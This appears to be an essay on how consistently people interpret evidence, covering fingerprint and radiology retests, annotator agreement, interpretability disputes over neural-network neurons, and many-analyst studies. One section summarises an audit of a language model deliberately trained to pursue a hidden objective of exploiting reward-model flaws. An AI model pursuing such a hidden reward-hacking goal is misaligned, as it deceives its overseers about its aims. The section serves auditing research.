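People can be inconsistent even when there is a correct answer. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each compare 25 pairs of fingerprints that they had already compared about seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. Each pair had one print of the kind found at crime scenes and one from a known person, and the researchers knew whether both came from the same finger.

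The examiners repeated 236 of their 265 correct identifications. Of the 29 they changed, 20 became "no conclusion" and nine became exclusions, meaning the examiner now wrongly said the prints came from different fingers. When the prints did come from different fingers, examiners repeated 426 of 470 exclusions, and the other 44 all became "no conclusion". Most changes were therefore about whether the evidence was sufficient, much like the differences in strictness among Kim and colleagues' experts.

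Examiners also had to judge whether each crime-scene print was good enough to identify someone. On the 197 prints they had disagreed about in the first test, they changed their own judgement 16.7% of the time, while two different examiners disagreed 24.8% of the time. Individual examiners' inconsistency alone would therefore produce about two-thirds of the disagreement between examiners. Ulery and colleagues put this share at about 70% for comparisons of prints from different fingers.

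The inconsistency was mostly in borderline cases. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or medium, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. When they had judged a print good enough to rule someone out but not to identify anyone, they repeated that verdict only 55% of the time.

Some differences between examiners persisted on retesting. The researchers retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly excluded a matching print, and the examiner repeated the mistake in 30% of them. They estimated that a different examiner would have made it only 19% of the time, partly because some examiners were much more prone to this error than others. A check by a colleague would therefore catch more of these errors than a second look by the same examiner. The test pairs were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply directly to ordinary casework.

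Radiologists can be less consistent. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation* (Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues, 2010), three experienced radiologists blindly re-read 60 scans, half of which they had originally reported on themselves and half of which someone else had. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that they had major discrepancies with 32% of their own earlier reports and 26% of other people's. It would be surprising if radiologists really disagreed more with themselves than with colleagues, and the six-point gap could easily be chance, because the two rates come from different, small sets of scans.

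A larger study did find that radiologists agreed more with themselves than with each other. In *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* (Watanabe, Retson and colleagues, 2023), seven radiologists graded breast density in 928 pairs of images, using four categories, with 100 of the pairs included twice. The average kappa was 0.83 between a radiologist's two readings and 0.70 between radiologists. If chance agreement was the same in both comparisons, radiologists' inconsistency with themselves would account for about 55% of the disagreement between them.

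When radiologists grade the same image differently the second time, the difference is usually small. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, one radiologist graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice. The two grades were the same for 69% of the images and one class apart for another 30%.

### Relabelling text

Labelling text is closer to interpreting a feature, since there is often no independent way to check the answer. But researchers who collect such labels rarely ask the same person to label the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the delay between the two rounds, and most of the others repeated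 the items within a single session.

They then ran their own test on four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether an expression refers to something. Sixteen people labelled 50 texts for each task, then labelled them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of the texts. On average, people repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time and matched another person's 66.7% of the time.

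Lasting differences between people were larger for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment, even though sentiment sounds more like a matter of opinion. For whether one sentence follows from another, self-agreement was 14 points higher than agreement with others (72.6% against 58.6%). For sentiment, it was 5.6 points higher (69.2% against 63.6%). People seem to have had fairly settled but different ideas of what "follows" means.

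An experiment on hate speech gave similar overall figures. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 speakers of German and English label 96 texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. Their average self-agreement was 74.5%, but one person repeated only 20% of their answers. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so this person either switched to a very different standard or made some mistake with the answers. Without this person, the average would have been about 77%.

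| Study | Agreement with self | Agreement with others | Share of disagreement that inconsistency would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, disputed prints | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, four text tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, hate speech | 74.5% | 64.2% | 71% |

The last column is the self-disagreement rate divided by the disagreement rate between people. In all three cases, lasting differences between people account for only a quarter to a third of the disagreement. If interpretations of neurons follow the same pattern, much of the apparent difference in viewpoint comes from people answering hard questions inconsistently. Image ratings show a similar pattern. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people's repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673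 between different people.

These rates don't show why people are inconsistent. *Consistency is Key* proposes that an item is subjective if people agree with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they do neither. To check this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They often disagreed on the sorting, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and the categories they settled on didn't predict whether people agreed with themselves or with each other.

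The analogy is also imperfect because these annotators chose from two or three fixed answers, whereas someone who interprets a feature has to find a pattern and then name it. The closest example of repeated open interpretation comes from literature. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

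The expert divided the myths in much the same places each time, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but often gave the segments different functions, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29. The lower kappas somewhat overstate the change. In two of the myths, the expert tended to assign a similar sequence of functions but start them one short stretch of text earlier or later, and a line-by-line kappa counts every line in between as a disagreement. The evidence also comes from this one expert, who had invented the seven functions, and only language models annotated the myths for comparison.

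### A study that would settle it

A proper retest for interpretability would take little time. Twenty people could each describe the same 60 neurons twice. Mechanical Turk workers took half a minute per neuron for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, so each session would last about half an hour at that pace. The study would yield 1,200 comparisons between a person's first and second descriptions of a neuron, nearly as many as the 1,403 repeat comparisons that Ulery and colleagues had for fingerprint quality.

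All participants should see the same neurons, so that both agreement rates come from the same items. The set should include both clear and ambiguous neurons, as judged by people who aren't taking part, because a set of only clear ones would make everyone look consistent. In the second session, the neurons should appear in a new order, mixed with some new ones, and participants shouldn't be able to see their earlier answers. Ideally, they wouldn't know that any neurons were repeats.

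Participants should also take a prediction test each time. The test would show whether someone who writes "brown snakes" in March and "long, thin objects" in April has changed their mind or only their wording. It would also show whether people who changed their minds had become more accurate.

People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which makes them look more consistent than they are and makes differences between people look more lasting. A longer delay reduces this problem. According to *AVRA* (2019), ratings of brain scans made a week apart agreed substantially better than ratings spread over as much as 16 months. Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues (2010), in *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, waited at least six months before showing four radiologists the same 65 lung scans again, to limit the influence of the first reading. Each radiologist's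 second verdict, normal or abnormal, matched their first on 68% to 83% of the scans.

So long a wait may not be necessary. Fingerprint examiners who saw a print again within the first test, typically after a week, repeated 92.2% of their judgements of its quality, compared with 89.7% after seven months. In the hate-speech experiment, consistency didn't decline further between two and eight weeks. People in that experiment saw half the texts in the other language the second time, and were slightly more consistent on those (76.9% against 72.3%). They would probably have been less consistent on them if they were relying on memory of the wording. A longer wait could still matter for a row of brown snakes, which may be easier to remember than an online comment.

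A longer delay gives people more time to learn, and learning makes them contradict their earlier answers for good reasons, which would look like noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examines this by comparing how annotators label the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation job. A third session would help separate learning from noise. If people's changes are random, their first and third answers will match as often as their second and third. If they have learned something and then settled on it, the second and third will match more often. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes Krippendorff's warning that retests can also pick up carelessness and the lower standards of tired annotators, so the sessions should be short.

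A change in software between sessions could also distort the results. Four weeks after their first session, the radiologists in Watanabe and colleagues' study graded the same mammograms again, this time with a model's grade on the screen. Kappa rose to 0.95 between a radiologist's two readings and to 0.88 between radiologists. The model may have helped them with borderline images, but they may also have deferred to it, since the task was now to say whether they agreed with its grade. Some of the researchers worked for the company that developed the model. If people interpreted the same neurons twice, a machine-written label shown only in the second session could have the same effect, so they would need to see the same images in the same software both times.

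## Cases in which researchers read the same network differently

A retest shows whether a person's answer changes when the evidence stays the same. In ordinary research, people more often change their answers because of new evidence. The most public example concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. Nick Cammarata helped write the best-known account of its neurons in 2020 and rejected much of that account in October 2026.

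### A neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these had some subtle feature in common. Synthetic images optimised to activate the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious shared shape. The researchers concluded that the neuron was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated features.

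They also described a circuit in which one neuron detected cars by combining windows, bodywork and wheels. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They took this as a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity.

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent cars, dogs and boats. It can give each a direction, 120 degrees apart:

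car = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect cars, a later neuron multiplies the two activities by the two numbers for "car", adds the results and turns a negative total into zero. The dog and boat detectors do the same with their own numbers. If the picture shows only a car, the totals are 1 for car and −0.5 for each of the others, so only the car detector responds. If it shows a car and a dog, both detectors get 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. Neither of the two neurons has a simple meaning. If large networks work like this, naming their neurons makes little sense, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

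Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now says that both examples were misread. Superposition is useful only if later neurons recover "car" from the dog neurons, and Cammarata reports that none do. The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that the 2020 team showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. This part of the dispute is factual, since anyone can trace the connections from the dog neurons to see whether later neurons use the combination.

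Under a new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This contradicts *Zoom In*, and a prediction test could decide between the two. If the neuron is responding to the V shape, it should respond to a V on a plain background and respond less to a cat or car photographed from an angle that hides the V.

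The last layer of InceptionV1 looked even worse in the early work, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools. He added later improvements to the architecture, retrained the network on the same data at the same size, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

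These results are good evidence that the confusing layers were avoidable. They are weaker evidence about what the original neurons do, because the retrained network has different neurons. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. They seemed to expand step by step to detect related things. In another of the essay's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

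Someone who sees only the trained neuron will think "iy" and "do it yourself" are unrelated. The neuron's training history explains why it responds to both, but doesn't make them one concept, and anyone predicting when the neuron will respond still has to know both. The two sides could agree on every response the neuron gives and still disagree about whether to call it polysemantic.

### What the 90% figure counts

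The essay drew attention mainly because it made a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Neurons in such models can activate in both directions, with opposite effects on later layers, so it is reasonable to describe the two poles separately.

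But the 90% figure is for poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main function in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have two unrelated functions, one for each sign.

Cammarata says that the figure also depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who counts these weak responses may find that each neuron represents several things, while one who counts only strong responses will find one. A neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages could likewise be counted as representing one thing or two. Cammarata thinks the count matters little, because the important question is whether the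 things that share a neuron are related. That is a fair answer to the claim that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but another careful researcher could examine the same poles and report a figure well below 90%.

Some of the apparent extra functions were artifacts of the software. The *Titanic* neuron often responds just before the word "boat", but the tool analyzed only the preceding text, so these responses seemed unrelated.

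The essay contrasts its estimate with two much less encouraging results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues reported a median score of 0 for neurons in a one-layer model. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the difference doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion has moved.

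### Testing the neurons

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more detailed tests of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check, but the paper relies less on anyone's sense of what counts as one concept because it groups a neuron's responses by their causes and effects inside the network. Most neurons had either a single group or one that was far more important than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

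They also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested how well the descriptions predicted its behaviour. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom comes close to matching the description. Even a 5% error rate matters when strong responses are rare. If a neuron responded strongly to one passage in a hundred, and the language model misjudged 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron.

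In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues simulated the neuron's activity word by word from its description. Switching the neuron off made the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations. So the descriptions carry a good deal of information about the neurons, however one defines "one thing".

Some of the disagreement about polysemanticity comes from whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the fourth Gospel (John). Its inputs alone would make it a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to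 say "John". An automated description of what activates it didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is a useful check from outside Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work. But three months earlier, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had described neurons as polysemantic because each one contributes to several features, depending on the context. The two statements are compatible if a neuron contributes one thing at a time but different things in different contexts.

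| Source | What was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | A neuron's whole range of activity | Median score 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | One sign of a neuron's activation | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Causes and effects of a neuron's important activations | Most have one dominant group |
| Shone and Dunlap | What a neuron adds to the output in one case | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer |

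### What the critics dispute

Few of the critics claim to have examined the same neurons and interpreted them differently. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues had reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token, or piece of text, to a few of its many sub-networks. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and left alone another sub-network that is always switched on. With that sub-network included, inneratom-ai puts the share of neurons kept at about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

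The critics then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000.

This result doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because all 286,000 neurons might have clear meanings. But it suggests that even if they do, those meanings alone won't provide a short explanation of why a model chose a word. That may be why people can assess the field so differently. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still agree with Hilton, since understanding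 a model also requires knowing how its neurons interact.

Others thought the essay concluded too much from its evidence. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to the same summary, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

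The choice of texts could matter too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would still work on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The dataset effect in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* suggests they might not. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text could fail on the unusual text that safety researchers care about.

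Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression more, and Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, each camp may have been generalising from a different part of the network.

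The dispute was still open at the end of November 2026. The most relevant test would be to have several people judge the same poles using a written rule for what counts as one job, then compare their answers with each other and with the neurons' behaviour on new text. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

### Two algorithms for combining rearrangements

Researchers can also disagree about a network small enough to study completely. One well-studied task uses the 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing b and then a. The 120 rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and networks with one hidden layer can learn to combine them perfectly.

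Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks use representation theory, which replaces each rearrangement with a matrix, or grid of numbers. The simplest version is a grid of five rows and five columns, with a 1 in row 2, column 4 if the card in position 4 moves to position 2. Multiplying the grids for a and b gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. To score a possible answer c, the network in effect computes

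score(c) = trace(M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹)

where M(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. With these simple grids, the score is the number of cards that c puts in the right place. The correct answer scores 5, and a wrong one scores at most 3, because if four cards are in the right place, the fifth must be too. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found in the networks are more compact, but they work on the same principle. As evidence, they showed that the networks' weights and outputs closely matched the patterns these matrices predict, and that removing those patterns damaged performance.

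Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move a card from one particular position to another. If b moves a card from position 1 to position 4, and a moves the card in position 4 to position 2, then the answer must move a card from position 1 to position 2. Only 24 of the 120 candidates do this, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one. Stander and colleagues found neurons whose activity depended on which coset an input belonged to, and they tested their account by intervening on the networks. They pointed out that Chughtai and colleagues had reported a different algorithm for the same problem.

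The two accounts are closer than they look, because the simple grid records coset membership. Each of its entries is 1 for the rearrangements in one coset and 0 for all the others. A network that works with cosets will therefore also have activity that matches the matrices. A good fit to the matrices is not enough to show that the network multiplies them, which makes this a practical case of non-identifiability.

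Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) combined the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They argue that the networks use sets of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. The rearrangements that carry one vector in the set to another form a coset, so both earlier teams had described part of the same structure.

They tested the account by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Running all 14,400 (120 × 120) pairs of inputs gives a network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter calculation that still guarantees a minimum accuracy. Their calculation was three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on this task. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations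 alone.

That settles the question for a little under half of the networks. For the rest, the explanation may be wrong, incomplete, or right but translated too loosely into a proof. Each team in the original disagreement also trained its own network, so they were not strictly disagreeing about the same one, and training can produce different solutions from different random starting points.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

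A dispute about another small model ended within about a year, because the two sides were using different words for the same squares. In the board game Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

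Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of the board by training probes to predict from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activity, were wrong about 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the model. The model therefore seemed to represent the board, but in a form that weighted sums couldn't recover.

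Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) re-examined the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Wattenberg had also worked on the first study. The three trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and in the later layers the probes were right more than 99% of the time.

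The new labels make sense because the model has to predict moves for both players. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and that player's colour changes every turn.

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | the player to move | black |
| Black | the opponent | white |
| White | the player to move | white |
| White | the opponent | black |

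To work out a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. This is the XOR problem again, which a nonlinear probe can solve but a weighted sum of the two facts cannot. Li and colleagues' better probes were therefore converting the model's "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white".

Both teams' measurements were correct. The only mistake was to infer from the failure of linear probes for colour that the model had no linear representation of the board. Both teams also changed the model's activity to flip a disc in its internal board, and the moves it predicted changed to fit the new position. Nanda and colleagues did this simply by adding or subtracting the direction their probe had found, which is strong evidence that the model uses that direction. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) addresses the separate question of how the model works out the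 board, and argues that it relies on many local rules that each cover particular squares and situations.

### A blind audit with an answer key

These cases became well known because researchers disagreed. Researchers rarely publish a paper to report that a second look at a circuit gave the same result, so counting published disputes doesn't measure how often they disagree. Measuring that would require several teams to independently examine the same network, chosen before anyone knew whether they would agree.

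Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents about these flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

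Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Among other methods, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data.

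The researchers had built the objective into the model, so they could check whether a team's conclusion was correct. A team counted as successful only if it identified that objective, so the three successful teams were bound to agree about it. The success of all three teams with full access is more informative, though three is a small number. The fourth team had much less evidence to work with, so its failure doesn't count as variation between people.

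The audit was also easier in one important way than interpreting an ordinary network, because the training data contained documents that described the reward models' flaws in plain English. A team that noticed the chocolate could search the data for an explanation, whereas nobody has written down what a neuron in InceptionV1 is for.

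## Other sciences: one theory or dataset, several readings

Physicists have used the same equations for quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave at very small scales, for about a century. They still disagree about what those equations describe, and they have never had a known correct answer to check their interpretations against. If people can accept all of a theory's predictions and interpret it differently, they could also disagree about how to interpret a neural network whose weights everyone can read.

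### A theory with agreed equations

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, and also invited attendees of a centenary meeting. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports that 1,101 people answered. Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025) gives the response rate as 7%. People who care about interpretation were probably more likely to reply, and CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) suggests that the survey may have missed many physicists who just do the calculations.

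Physicists can disagree about quantum mechanics while doing the same calculations. Suppose an electron may turn up in a left or a right detector. The theory describes the electron with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to each possibility, say 0.6 to left and 0.8 to right. Squaring the numbers gives the probabilities, 36% and 64%, and physicists of every school get the same answer. If the left detector then clicks, they give different accounts of what happened.

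| Interpretation | Share of respondents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | The electron had no definite position until the measurement gave it one |
| Epistemic approaches | 17% | Only the observer's information changed |
| Many worlds | 15% | Both outcomes occurred, in separate branches of the universe |
| Pilot wave | 7% | The electron was heading left all along, guided by a wave |
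| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | A physical process made the wavefunction collapse, with no need for an observer |
| Relational | 4% | The electron is on the left relative to the detector |

The interpretations of quantum mechanics broadly predict the same results, except for spontaneous collapse, which changes the theory's main equation. That makes it a rival theory, and experiments have so far found no evidence for the change.

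Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or just the best they knew of. People who chose the same interpretation didn't always mean the same thing by it. Of those who favoured Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction represents something real, and 63% said it only gives information about probabilities. The philosopher Tim Maudlin told Gizmodo that the survey's categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers, so some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire.

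Physicists also change their minds. In an earlier poll of 33 people, 21% had switched interpretation of quantum mechanics several times, and one respondent sometimes did so several times a day, according to MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013). The poll relied on people's recollections and didn't retest them, but someone who can switch that often without getting different results evidently doesn't need a settled interpretation to do the calculations.

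Nobody has yet shown that a neural network has two conflicting explanations that no possible experiment could separate. In quantum physics, many worlds and the pilot wave come close to being such a pair. But anyone who accepts the pilot-wave view that the electron was heading left all along must reject many worlds, so both sides assume there is a fact to disagree about. Experiments can also narrow the options unexpectedly. In the 1960s, John Bell proposed a way to test whether particles could have definite properties before measurement while being influenced only by their immediate surroundings. Gibney reports that experiments have since ruled out this combination, and that 58% of respondents expect experimental results to help decide between the remaining approaches.

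The comparison with networks is limited because nobody disputes what a network contains. On the pilot-wave account, part of an electron's state always stays hidden, but researchers can record every number in a network without disturbing it. They disagree about how to summarise those numbers.

### Understanding as a skill

Physicists can understand quantum mechanics without settling what the theory implies about what exists, according to an account that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005. Their criterion, set out in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

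Someone who understands that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules can predict that heating a sealed container of it will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much. The molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Similarly, electrons that pass through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen, and physicists can predict that the pattern will change if a detector shows which slit each electron used, whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics they favor.

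Whether a person can do this depends on their skills. De Regt developed the account in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), which covers nearly three centuries of physics. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book argues that mechanical models and visual pictures made theories intelligible in some contexts but not in others. *Technological Understanding* (2025) notes de Regt's conclusion that intelligibility isn't an intrinsic property of a theory. Intelligibility then depends on the audience, but it isn't a matter of taste, because anyone can ask a student what happens to the pressure when the gas gets hotter and check the answer against what the theory implies.

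The theory may still be false. *Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, so scientists can gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. Similarly, in interpretability, someone can know exactly what the "brown snakes" interpretation of the ResNet neuron predicts, even if the neuron does the opposite.

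Besides intelligibility, de Regt requires an explanation to be consistent and fit the evidence before a phenomenon counts as understood. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, invented to fit known facts, seems to meet all these conditions. Anyone can make up such a story about a neuron after seeing the fifteen images that activate it most.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that people often accept an explanation because it feels right, and that this feeling comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight. Alchemists surely had this feeling, and so did the ancient physician Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that modern scientists also overestimate how deeply they understand things. Among the lay users Nimmo and colleagues tested, self-rated understanding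 was almost unrelated to test scores.

de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, replied by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding. Trout's argument does less damage to a criterion about what people can do than to one about how they feel. It is a more serious problem for studies that ask people whether an explanation makes sense and treat the answer as evidence that they have understood the model.

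### Many teams, one dataset

Scientists who agree on a theory can still draw different conclusions from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Gould and colleagues (2025) report in *Same data, different analysts* that the teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, which means from 11% lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found that darker-skinned players had higher odds of a red card and that the effect was statistically significant.

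The teams may not all have been answering the same question. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which describes a similar project in epidemiology, cites a reanalysis that found four interpretations of the red-card question and attributed the spread of results to the question being unclear. For example, one team might ask whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall, while another asks whether they get more than lighter-skinned players in the same position. The correct answers to these two questions could differ.

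Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) left less room for this by asking for yes-or-no answers to nine specific hypotheses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions. Each hypothesis was that activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for another, 21% did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, so two teams picked at random would give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time. The choice of software explained some of the variation, but much of it remained unexplained.

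Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists and gave each team one of two datasets. The first was about whether young blue tits grow less when they have more siblings in the nest. In most of the 141 usable results, they did, but the effect ranged from large to almost none, and a few results were significant in the opposite direction. The second was about whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, yet about a third of the 85 results were significant in one direction or the other. Peer reviewers rated the methods without seeing the results, and their ratings were not strongly related to how far a result was from the average.

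How large such disagreements look depends on the measure, as with kappa and percent agreement. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of their estimates, 25% were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and 58% were not significant. But *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) reported that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the estimates were therefore close to zero, even though they fell into three groups when classified by statistical significance.

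The organisers of these projects may have picked questions that were unusually open to different analyses. To avoid this, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) used a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses by 457 people.

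| Outcome of a reanalysis | Share |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original study | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

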